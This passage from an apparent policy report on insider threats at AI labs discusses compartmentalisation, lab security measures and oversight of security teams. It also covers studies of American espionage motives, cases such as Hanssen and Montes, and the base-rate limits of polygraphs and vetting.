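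The main recommendation is to divide sensitive work into compartments, so that people see only what their jobs require. This limits what one disloyal employee can take, even if a foreign state placed her there and nobody detects her.

They illustrate this with an invented lab whose training team has found a much cheaper way to train models. A researcher on another team is deciding which data to collect and needs to know how the method's efficiency depends on the data. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop.

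At the second level, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At the third level, the compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. A member prepares a summary that leaves out the method. The monitoring system records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have not exchanged material before.

At the fourth level, two members must approve the request, and her copy carries a mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. At the fifth, the two teams work in separate secure buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team. A security officer reviews the summary before anyone hands it over.

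She gets a useful answer at every level except perhaps the first, where she gets far more than she needs. But the answer takes longer with each successive level, and she has to know what to ask. A researcher who happens to read another team's notes may spot a connection neither team was looking for, which is much less likely when every exchange starts with a formal request.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies in defence contracting and other regulated industries already work under measures like those at the third level. The fourth and fifth levels would change daily life far more, with strict travel rules and possibly housing on site. The experts they consulted strongly agreed that labs need compartments. They disagreed about the burden, but most experts on both sides accepted that compartments were needed for security and that the burden would be heavy.

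At the fifth level, only people cleared by a single country, such as cleared US citizens, may see certain ideas. The strictest limits on access therefore depend on clearances rather than replacing them, and so exclude most foreign staff.

AI tools can also undermine compartments. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an employee material from a compartment she doesn't belong to, even if she didn't ask for it. The lab therefore has to restrict what the assistant can read for her as well as what she can open herself.

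### What the labs have done

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in the summer of 2024 and sped up the effort after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. While OpenAI was developing o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI called this kind of restriction "information tenting", according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*.

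By 2025 OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. It required fingerprint scans to enter some areas and blocked outside network connections unless someone had explicitly approved them.

These measures were poorly suited to the event that hastened them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Outsiders can try this through a public product, where a fingerprint scanner can't stop them. The measures make more sense as protection against insiders and intruders.

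Some employees found the compartments almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. McKay adds that the company has since refined the system. All-or-nothing access is as much a security problem as an inconvenience. If the data researcher in the invented lab can be told only the whole method or nothing, her employer will either slow her work or tell her far more than she needs to know.

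The enclosed office areas and turnstiles at OpenAI in 2026 continue the same approach. Constantin reports that OpenAI's private and public meeting rooms are now in separate areas with different access rules. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Meta's rule applies need-to-know sensibly, because a senior job elsewhere in the company is not a reason to see unreleased research.

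The number of people who can copy a lab's weights would be a better measure of insider risk than its doors and turnstiles, the security that visitors and journalists can most easily see. Recent estimates that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 suggest that both still need to do more to limit who can copy the weights.

### Who checks the security team

Someone has to grant permissions, run the monitoring software and decide which alerts to pursue. A disloyal person in that job could do more harm than most disloyal researchers could. Robert Hanssen, for example, spied for Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the FBI.

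Some of RAND's advice makes it more important that the security team itself be trustworthy. At SL4, RAND recommends giving the team "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from developers and company leaders, including a veto over decisions that weaken security. It also recommends monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Both measures help against a disloyal researcher or a careless executive, but they mean that fewer people can tell whether the security team is behaving properly.

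Separate reporting lines can help, because a manager in charge of both the people who grant access and the people who review its use could conceal misuse by either group. A lab could have a small audit team review the security staff's actions and report to the board. Neither team should be able to edit the logs, which is one reason RAND wants hardware to protect the logs at SL4. RAND also wants employees to know how to report suspicions outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

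Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and rotation between duties at their fourth level. Banks have long used the same idea, because whoever covers for an absent employee may notice irregularities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend an independent security assessment of each compartment.

Outside testers can check whether the limits work. For SL3, RAND recommends giving a skilled external team an employee's credentials to see how well the lab would withstand a real insider. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, with rapid repairs for serious flaws. These agencies can imitate a hostile state better than a commercial firm can. But they would also learn where each lab is weakest, and they have had disloyal insiders of their own.

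For a simpler kind of audit, Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs confidentially tell a regulator roughly how many people hold each kind of access, including access to the weights of retired models and to versions with weaker safety filters. Labs would also describe their logging and their rules for joint approval. A regulator that saw the number of people with access to the weights rise from 40 to 400 could ask why. However, Delaney and colleagues caution that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators have the capacity to assess them.

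### Talk, memory and advice

File controls do little to protect conversations. If the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, which he denies, are true, OpenAI's rules barred him from the executives' conference room but did not keep him out. The company's file controls may have worked while the conversations in that room went unprotected.

RAND recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices at SL3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions at their fourth level. These measures protect a meeting from people who aren't supposed to hear it, but not from a disloyal person who was invited.

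RAND's option of letting engineers work freely on an isolated network depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. That is true of weights, since nobody can memorise a terabyte, but not of a training method short enough to remember. Dividing work into compartments reduces how much each person knows, but an employee who leaves for a rival or returns to her home country still remembers the part she worked on. The lab's best protection may be that such ideas go out of date.

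Access limits do the least to prevent biased advice. An evaluator who wants a model released or stopped can slant his summary using only the access his job gives him, then send it through the approved channel. No data leaves the network, and the logs look normal. Requiring a second signature adds little if the second person reads only the summary. A lab could have another team repeat the most important tests and report to a different executive, though this would take time and give more people access to a dangerous model. Strict compartments make a slanted summary harder to catch because fewer colleagues can check it against the raw results.

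## How often family and national ties lead insiders to spy

A lab has to choose who can copy its model weights, and some of the candidates will have parents in China or a brother in Iran. Whether this should count against them depends partly on how often such ties lead people to spy. Most of the evidence comes from Americans who betrayed their government. People born abroad are overrepresented among the spies caught, but almost nobody with foreign ties spies, and some of the most damaging spies had no family connection to the country they served.

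### Why Americans have spied since 1947

PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre on personnel security, keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 of them. Courts convicted most, but the database also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear.

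Coders recorded each person's motives from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. If they found several, they picked a primary one. Herbig calls this "necessarily a subjective judgment" and notes that spies tend to describe their motives favorably after their arrest. The table shows each person's only or primary motive, by when the spying began.

| Only or primary motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
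|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation (pleasing someone) | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 (1%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Since 1990 divided loyalties have been almost as important a motive for spying as money. But Herbig uses the term for any commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, including communism and terrorist groups. A woman who spies for Cuba because she admires its revolution therefore counts the same as a man who spies for the country where he grew up. Part of the increase in cases involving divided loyalties also comes from a change in what PERSEREC counts, since its recent cases include more leaks, illegal exports and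 work as an unregistered foreign agent, as well as theft of military secrets.

Herbig's executive summary gives lower figures for the latest period, 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties. These are shares of all the motives that coders recorded, and many people had more than one. Of the 67 people, 37 (55%) were motivated at least partly by money and 30 (45%) at least partly by divided loyalties.

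Naturalised citizens made up 34% of the latest group, but are less than a tenth of all US citizens. Coders found divided loyalties in 17 of these 23, compared with 13 of the 44 who were American by birth. This is the study's best evidence that origins matter, although coders may see divided loyalties more readily in people born abroad.

The study can't show how well having a foreign relative predicts spying, because it includes only people who spied. Coders found foreign relatives for 31 of the 67 spies. Whether that share is unusually high depends on how common foreign relatives are among people in similar jobs who don't spy.

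*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, separates ideology from loyalty to a second country. It covers 83 people who took Defense Department material, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Among the 79 whose motives the researchers could identify, money was a motive for 40, ideology for 25, and revenge and career ambition for 13 each. Loyalty divided between two countries was a motive for only nine. Nearly all the offenders were men, but the researchers otherwise found "no demographic profile" of the people most likely to steal.

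Some newer evidence comes from Europe, but it is second-hand. The security site breached.company summarises a study of 70 people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024. According to its summary, 41 of them received money, and recruiters in the Baltic states often appealed to the divided loyalties of Russian speakers.

### Spying rates by birthplace

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, compares rates of spying among immigrants and native-born Americans. He identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 had birthplaces he couldn't establish. The largest foreign-born groups came from China (184), Mexico (172) and Iran (84).

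Nowrasteh estimated that a native-born American had about a 1 in 13.1 million chance each year of spying and getting caught. For a foreign-born person, the chance was about 1 in 2.2 million, six times as high. He directed immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

Nowrasteh defines a spy very broadly, however. More than half of the 1,485 people he counted had broken the law on arms exports, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Those 281 include 170 of the 172 Mexican-born "spies". In a post for the Cato Institute, he acknowledged that many of his cases had no clear link to national security. But removing the Mexican arms cases would also remove 105 native-born Americans, so the overall gap would barely change. The foreign-born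 rate would still be nearly six times the native-born rate.

Selective investigation could inflate the gap. Nowrasteh quotes a former prosecutor, Mark Rasch: "If you're looking everywhere for spies, you will find spies everywhere". Nowrasteh's count includes people still awaiting trial and people convicted of lesser offences found during a spying inquiry, such as lying to investigators. If the FBI examines Chinese-born scientists more closely than their colleagues, as critics said it did under the China Initiative, it will also find more of their false statements.

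Immigrants also hold a larger share of engineering and research jobs than of jobs in general, so they are more likely to have access to information worth stealing. Comparing foreign-born engineers with native-born engineers would be fairer and might show a smaller gap in commercial spying.

Other features of the data could make the gap look smaller than it is. Clearance rules keep most non-citizens away from state secrets, so they have fewer chances to steal them. Nowrasteh also includes temporary visitors in the foreign-born population. Tourists who stay for a week have little time to spy, so including them lowers the apparent rate for immigrants who live in the country. The true ratio could be higher or lower than six.

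Court records also omit thefts that companies handled privately and spies who were never caught, who were probably better trained. Nowrasteh warns that the spies he could identify may be very different from the rest.

Even if the sixfold gap is real, it isn't enough to decide what a lab should do. Suppose that people who can copy a frontier model's weights are a thousand times as likely to spy as the general population, because foreign states want those weights. (The multiplier is invented, but some large one seems reasonable.) If 1,000 people can copy the weights and half of them were born abroad, the lab can expect about one spy every four years. Replacing all 500 foreign-born employees with native-born ones would reduce this to about one every 13 years, a fall of 71%. But in any given year, only about one in 2,200 of the employees replaced would have spied.

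Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 1,000 to 50, with the same mix of birthplaces, would reduce the expected number of spies by 95%, to one every 75 years. The reduction would be somewhat smaller if foreign services concentrated on those 50. Someone who favors restrictions by birthplace could support both measures, but a lab worried enough to exclude people by birthplace should first review whether 1,000 people need to be able to copy the weights.

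### Attachment to a country

Ben-Ami Kadish was born in Connecticut, grew up in British-ruled Palestine and served in the US military during the Second World War. He later worked as an engineer at an Army weapons centre in New Jersey. From 1979 to 1985, according to Herbig, an Israeli official phoned him with the titles of classified documents. Kadish took the documents home from the library, and the official photographed them in Kadish's basement. They included material on nuclear weapons and the Patriot missile system.

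Kadish took no money while he was spying, and he later told the court he had thought he was "helping the state of Israel without harming the United States". The FBI arrested him in 2008, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent. The judge fined him $50,000 but did not send him to prison.

The situation of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer born in China, was closer to that of a lab employee. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2009 and later sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison. Jaros and colleagues report that he was proud of how much money he had saved Boeing but also wanted to help China. If Boeing had asked whether he was loyal to the company, he might have sincerely said yes.

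National attachment is a well-documented motive in cases like these, where the spy explained it himself, but it is much harder to use as a warning sign. Nobody could have detected Kadish's attachment from his birthplace, and millions of people love a second country without stealing for it.

### Ideological conviction

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 to escape the Nazis. He became a British subject in 1942 and went to Los Alamos in 1944 to work on the atomic bomb. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, confessed in 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence.

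Theodore Hall, born in New York, joined the same laboratory at 18. In the autumn of 1944 he went to New York on leave and sought out Soviet representatives. He later said he had feared what might happen if only the United States had nuclear weapons after the war. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the main evidence was in secret Soviet cables that American codebreakers had deciphered, and the government didn't want to reveal them in court. Prosecutors never charged him. The public learned what he had done only in the mid-1990s, so for half a century he would have been missing from any count of convicted spies.

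Neither Fuchs nor Hall spied for the country of his birth. A ban on German-born scientists would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Hall. It would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, gave away no secrets, and would have been very hard to replace.

The evidence for ideology as a motive is probably stronger than the evidence for any of the family mechanisms. It includes confessions and deciphered cables, and in the sample that Jaros and colleagues studied, ideology was a motive for almost three times as many people as loyalty to a second country was. But political opinions are common and usually harmless, so they make a poor test for employment.

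### Recruitment through relatives

In October 2005 the FBI arrested Tai Mak and his wife at Los Angeles airport as they were leaving for China. Their luggage contained an encrypted disk with files about US Navy technology. The files came from Tai's brother Chi, a Chinese-born American citizen who worked on quiet electric propulsion for warships at a defence contractor in California. Chi's wife helped copy the files, and Tai's son helped encrypt them.

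A jury convicted Chi Mak in 2007 of conspiring to export defence technology and acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, and a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison. Four of his relatives pleaded guilty to playing lesser roles. The files were not classified, and Mak's lawyers argued that much of the information was already public.

The Chi Mak case is good evidence that a spy can use relatives as helpers and couriers, but weaker evidence that relatives draw people into spying. Herbig describes Mak as a Chinese sleeper agent who had passed on information for decades, which suggests he was already spying before his younger relatives became involved. The relatives who helped him lived in California, so a lab that asked only about relatives in China would have missed them.

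Nathaniel Nicholson became a spy through his father, Harold, who was also American. Harold, a former CIA officer, was in prison for spying for Russia. Nathaniel met Russian officials on Harold's behalf, passed on what Harold remembered, and collected money. According to Herbig, Nathaniel received five years' probation.

About 40% of the people in Herbig's database who started spying after 1990 were recruited, and the rest volunteered. Family or friends brought in about 40% of the recruits, or roughly one in six of everyone in that post-1990 group. This figure combines relatives with friends and does not show how many of them lived abroad.

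### Threats to relatives abroad

Clearance officials worry about Zhao's parents mainly because someone in China could threaten them to pressure Zhao. This mechanism has the least support in the records of convicted spies. In Herbig's data, coercion was the only or main motive for five of the 68 people who began spying before 1980 and for none of the 141 who began later. It was a lesser motive for two people in each of the later periods.

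These figures cover every kind of coercion. Herbig points out that two older methods, threatening relatives behind the Iron Curtain and threatening to expose someone as gay, largely disappeared. Jaros and colleagues list blackmail, including threats the person only believed were real, as a motive for five of the 79 offenders they studied. They do not say how many of these threats concerned relatives.

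The well-documented case of William Sebold predates the periods both studies cover. Sebold, a German-born American citizen, was visiting his mother in Germany in 1939 when German intelligence officers pressed him to spy in the United States. He agreed because he feared for his family, then secretly reported the approach to the American consulate in Cologne. When he returned to New York, the FBI set him up with an office and a radio station, which he used to feed the Germans misleading information. His work led to the conviction of 33 people in a German spy ring.

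A rule against employing people with relatives in Germany would have deprived the FBI of Sebold, one of its most useful sources. But he could help only because he felt able to approach an American official.

The small number of known cases since 1980 should not reassure labs too much. The clearance system tends to refuse people with close relatives in hostile countries, as Zhao's case illustrated, so the record shows little about how they would respond to pressure. An employee who gives in to a threat may hide it after her arrest to protect her family, and one who refuses and tells no one never enters the data. Threats may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, but the available evidence can't show how often they work.

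### Ana Montes

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years, though she had no family tie to the country. Her parents were from Puerto Rico, her father had been a US Army doctor, and her brother and sister both worked for the FBI. While she was spying, she became one of the US government's leading analysts of Cuba.

*Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a partly censored report by the Defense Department's inspector general, describes how Montes's case began. In the early 1980s, she was working at the Justice Department and studying at Johns Hopkins University. American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua outraged her, but most of her fellow students and professors felt the same way, so her opinions would hardly have made her stand out.

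In the summer of 1984 a classmate asked Ana Montes to translate news articles about Nicaragua for some friends. Herbig identifies the classmate as Marta Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence had recruited the year before. That December the two women had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official, and Montes agreed on the spot to help. Three months later she travelled secretly to Cuba through Madrid and Prague.

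Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 1985. She insisted that she chose the job herself, but during plea negotiations her lawyer said that the Cubans had steered her towards the agency and helped with her application.

Montes first worked on El Salvador and began working on Nicaragua in 1990. That year Nicaraguans voted out the left-wing government she had wanted to protect, which removed her original reason for spying. She continued because she now feared that the United States would invade Cuba, and in 1993 she moved to Cuban affairs. Montes said she would have refused payment. DoD OIG says she decided for herself what to give the Cubans, who were careful to treat her as a comrade.

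She decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building. Instead, she memorised what she read, made notes afterwards and met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually at Washington-area restaurants. On the agency's computers, she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work. Bag searches and download limits would not have caught her. Among much else, she gave Cuba the identities of four American undercover officers.

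The FBI arrested Ana Montes on 21 September 2001. According to Herbig, it moved quickly because officials feared she would pass on plans for the American response to the September 11 attacks. She pleaded guilty, received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023. One counterintelligence official attributed her capture to luck, telling the inspector general's reviewers, "We only really catch the dumb spies".

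Montes also had many chances to influence what her government believed about Cuba. She wrote assessments, briefed senior officials and advised the Pentagon's intelligence centre after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft in 1996. According to the DoD OIG, she claimed that she tried hard never to say or write anything she couldn't support with the available intelligence. Her superiors at the DIA gave her excellent ratings and awards, but some analysts and managers elsewhere found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America.

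Her claim is self-serving but plausible. Careless propaganda would have attracted attention, and she was useful to Cuba only while the Pentagon trusted her. But an analyst can support every sentence with a source and still mislead her readers by leaving out a better source or making a doubtful point sound certain.

The best-known dispute is over a 1998 Pentagon report that Montes helped draft, which concluded that Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States. In 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, cited her involvement as a reason to distrust the report. But several agencies had contributed to it, and an honest analyst could easily have reached the same conclusion, since Cuba's armed forces had shrunk badly after Soviet aid ended.

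A lab would face the same difficulty if it discovered that one of its safety evaluators had been working for someone else. Her finding that a model was safe to release might still be correct, but the lab could confirm this only by rechecking the raw results or repeating the tests. By then it might have released the model and several successors.

### What carries over to AI companies

Herbig's figures describe American citizens, many of whom had sworn an oath or held a clearance. Many people at frontier labs are foreign citizens who have never promised the United States anything, and most of their American colleagues have signed only an employment contract. A French researcher who hopes France will catch up in AI isn't betraying her country, though she would break her contract, and perhaps the law, if she sent home a training method. A lab can reasonably demand that she keep its secrets and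 report test results honestly, but it has less right to decide which country she hopes will succeed.

An insider who would never help a foreign army might see little harm in taking a useful file to a new job at a rival company. Companies were the victims in only 16% of Nowrasteh's cases, about 240 people in 30 years, but he left out civil suits over trade secrets, such as the one between xAI and its former engineer. These disputes may be the most common kind of insider theft at a technology company.

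Foreign companies and their governments sometimes benefit from the same technology. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes how Chinese factories learned to make parts for Western airliners, after which better-made fuselages appeared on Chinese fighter aircraft. In 2014, China made sharing technology between civilian and military users a national strategy. An engineer who joins a Chinese start-up for the salary could therefore help the army without intending to, which is one reason an insider's motive is a poor measure of the damage they do.

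The old cases may be most useful to labs for showing how recruiters behave. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born businessman in Louisiana, collected information for a contact in China. Herbig describes how Kuo offered James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, $800 to $1,500 for each opinion paper he wrote, and took him to China to play golf with the contact. Fondren later returned to the Pentagon and used classified information in some of his papers. Kuo also befriended Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst, paid for his gambling trips and promised him a share in a consulting firm. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan.

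Herbig attributes the two officials' conduct to money, friendship and hopes of a better career rather than to any attachment to China. Fondren's consulting business only ever had one client. Someone could approach a lab researcher in much the same way, by befriending them, always paying for dinner, and offering a small advisory fee and an invitation to speak. The lab might learn more by asking employees who pays them for outside advice than by asking where they were born.

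## How well vetting and monitoring find disloyal insiders

A lab can ask its researchers who pays them for outside advice, but some may lie, and others may answer truthfully and take their first payment years later. Checks also have to find a handful of disloyal people among thousands of loyal ones, so even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

### When insiders turn

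Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people and found only nine who had planned their careers around taking Defense Department material. On that count, a perfect test of intentions at the job interview would have stopped at most 11% of the 83. The true share may be lower, because the researchers' example of such planning was refusing a promotion to keep access to secrets, which a person can decide to do years after joining. It could also be higher if some of the other 74 hid their plans. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited before she joined the Pentagon's intelligence service, shows that someone already disloyal when hired can do great damage.

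Spies also tend to start in middle age. Of the Americans in Herbig's database who began spying in 1990 or later, 51% were at least 40 and 16% were under 30. Age isn't the same as time in the job, but many of them had probably passed their first background check long before they started spying.

Checks on current staff would not have covered some other spies. In the post-1990 group, 43% had no security clearance when they began spying. Across the whole database, 62 people had none. Of these, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets, and another ten relied on their memory of classified information. One of the ten was Ronald Pelton, who had left the National Security Agency before he went to the Soviets. A lab that vets only its current employees would miss a former engineer who remembers its secrets.

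Checks at hiring still help expose false identities, undisclosed jobs and existing debts. But Linwei Ding's uploads began three years after Google hired him, and Robert Hanssen began spying three years after he joined the FBI.

### Robert Hanssen's 25 years at the FBI

Hanssen became an FBI agent in 1976, after four years as a police officer in Chicago. In November 1979, eight months after moving to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he offered to spy for Soviet military intelligence. He spied in three periods until his arrest in February 2001. He gave Moscow the identities of dozens of people secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were later executed.

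The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found nothing in FBI agent Robert Hanssen's original background check to suggest he would spy. The reviewers thought that the low self-esteem and fascination with espionage he brought to the job mattered more than anything that happened to him there. It is hard to see how a recruiter could have used these traits to screen him out, since many FBI applicants are probably fascinated by espionage.

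Once he was inside, the signs were much more specific.

| When | What Hanssen did | How the FBI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing | Colleagues informally tried to limit his access; a supervisor heard of it but nobody recorded it |
| 1990 | Kept $5,000 in unexplained cash, which his wife found | His brother-in-law, also an agent, reported it; a supervisor dismissed the concern |
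| Between 1992 and 1994 | Broke into colleagues' computers and read files on Soviet cases | He presented it as a test that had exposed a security flaw, and nobody questioned him |
| 1996 | Underwent his only repeat background check | Investigators noted "red flags" but did not resolve them |
| Between 1995 and 2001 | Tried to install password-breaking software | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI accepted this |

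Hanssen's colleagues had reasons to think well of him, since he had six children, went to Mass every day and disliked communism. He also had an innocent explanation for most of what he did. Almost none of his conduct was recorded in his personnel or security file, so nobody had to judge the explanations together. The people who did the 1996 check had no access to those files or to his credit reports. They spoke mainly to referees he had chosen, and they didn't interview him.

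The FBI's best chance to catch Hanssen was probably in its computer logs. He ran thousands of searches on the FBI's case system, including searches for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing. People who later reviewed the case concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating. They had the benefit of hindsight, but few loyal agents would have repeatedly searched for a footbridge where he left packages.

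Poor document control made him harder to find. In 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources, and it set up a team to find out why. The team couldn't establish who at the FBI had had access to the two cases, so it investigated nobody. A lab with a short, accurate list of people who can copy its weights would at least know whom to investigate first.

In the 1990s the FBI became convinced that an innocent CIA officer was the spy. It found some of his behaviour suspicious and believed that an objective and scientific process had singled him out. It sent prosecutors a 70-page report that presented his guilt as certain, although several senior FBI managers doubted it. None of the FBI's routine checks had led it to Hanssen before it received information in late 2000 that identified him as the spy.

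### What polygraphs get wrong

The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. After the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to Moscow since 1985, some FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests. Their superiors refused, largely because they feared accusing loyal agents.

Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, relaying The Washington Post's account of a draft inspector general's report, adds that there were signs he had lied about his finances. If that account is right, the examiners deserve some of the blame, because they had reason to question him further and didn't. The polygraph did better with Harold Nicholson, the CIA officer who later drew his son into spying. Nicholson's responses in a routine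 test in 1995 helped draw investigators' attention to him.

Two well-known cases can't show how often the polygraph works. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of scientists for the US National Research Council, reviewed the research as a whole. The committee measured accuracy using 57 studies, all of which tested people on a specific event, usually a mock crime. Screening is harder because the questions are broader. An honest employee knows whether she took a file home yesterday, but she may be unsure whether she has ever revealed anything to an unauthorised person. The committee concluded that polygraphs do much better than chance on specific events but are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

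The study illustrates polygraph screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes an accuracy of 0.90, which it describes as higher than a real polygraph could achieve. At that level, a spy would look more deceptive on the test than a loyal employee nine times out of ten. Examiners can choose how deceptive a result must look before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
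|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. With the strict setting, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee judged this choice unacceptable and advised against relying on the test to screen federal employees. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had prompted the study, later narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

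The committee also found some evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or whom others already suspect, react to a polygraph as examiners expect liars to. A Chinese-born researcher who knows why the lab is testing her could be in both positions. The committee also found that people can learn to alter the responses a polygraph measures, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to teach its spies how. American labs mostly can't use polygraphs on job applicants, but the rarity of spies is a problem for any kind of check.

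### Five disloyal people among 5,000

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of them disloyal, and adopts a check that flags 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. These figures are invented and rather generous.

The check flags four of the five disloyal employees and misses the fifth. It also flags 5% of the 4,995 loyal ones, or about 250 people. The lab then has about 254 names, and the chance that any one of them is disloyal is 4 ÷ 254, or about 1.6%.

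A higher detection rate would hardly help. If the check caught all five, the chance would rise only to 2%. Fewer false alarms would help a great deal:

| Loyal staff wrongly flagged | Number of loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 44% |

The lab could instead run a second check on the 254 people flagged. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first check's, it would flag about 16 of them, three of whom would be disloyal. But errors are often related. If the first check flagged Zhao, the invented safety researcher, because she phones her parents in Chengdu every week, an investigator who worries about the same calls will flag her again. The second check needs to look at something different, such as whether she has opened files she had no reason to open.

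The National Research Council points out that to follow up, an employer must either stall the careers of many loyal people or pay for lengthy investigations to find the few who are disloyal. At a lab, 250 investigations might take a good part of the safety staff off sensitive work in the weeks before a release.

If the lab checks only the 50 people who can copy its weights, it will wrongly flag two or three of them. Each flag is no more reliable than before, but the lab can investigate every one carefully and then let most of those people continue in their jobs. If foreign services concentrated on this group, so that one in 100 were disloyal instead of one in 1,000, the chance that a flagged person was disloyal would rise to about 14%.

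### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting, which searches records automatically, is sensible because most insiders become disloyal well after they are hired. Hanssen had one repeat check in 25 years. Weekly checks would have given the FBI many more chances to catch him, but also more chances to wrongly flag loyal staff. If a yearly check wrongly flags 5% of loyal staff at random, about 23% of them will have been flagged at least once after five years. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but those who did would be worse off.

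Such a system can find disloyal people only if they leave traces in the records it searches. Jaros and colleagues compared their 83 offenders' behaviour before arrest with the guidelines that clearance officials use. In public sources, they found conduct matching the guideline on finances for 21 offenders and the one on crime for 25, so at least 37 had neither kind of problem on the public record. Money was the most common motive, but the researchers thought this reflected greed more than debt, and a credit alert won't flag someone who pays their bills on time but wants more money.

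Press and court accounts may omit a debt that a bank's records would show. The study also has no comparison group of loyal employees, so it doesn't show how many of them were in financial trouble too.

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began sharing classified information in an online chat group in 2022. By then the Defense Department had enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting, which checks records such as credit reports, but those records wouldn't show that someone was posting secrets to friends. People in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and the Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had not reported all they knew.

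Neither a single case nor a count of alerts can establish an error rate. Many alerts concern drink-driving or unpaid loans, and the people flagged may be loyal. To measure how well the system finds disloyalty, an evaluator would need to know how many disloyal people it missed, which is nearly impossible while they remain undiscovered. Martin and Mercer observe that many established practices in personnel security rest on limited evidence. When a vendor reports how many threats its product has found, lab managers can't judge the product's accuracy without also knowing how many loyal people it flagged and having some independent way to count the disloyal people it missed.

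### Watching what people do on their computers

Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as a large download at midnight or a search for a project the employee doesn't work on. It would have had a good chance of catching Hanssen in his last years as a spy, but it covers only activity on the network. Jaros and colleagues could establish how 45 offenders removed material. Ten used email or fax, 17 carried it out in a bag or other container, seven hid it in their clothing, and ten only memorised it. Some of these cases date from the 1980s, when paper was more common, but network monitoring would also miss someone photographing a screen, as the engineers were accused of doing before a trip to Iran.

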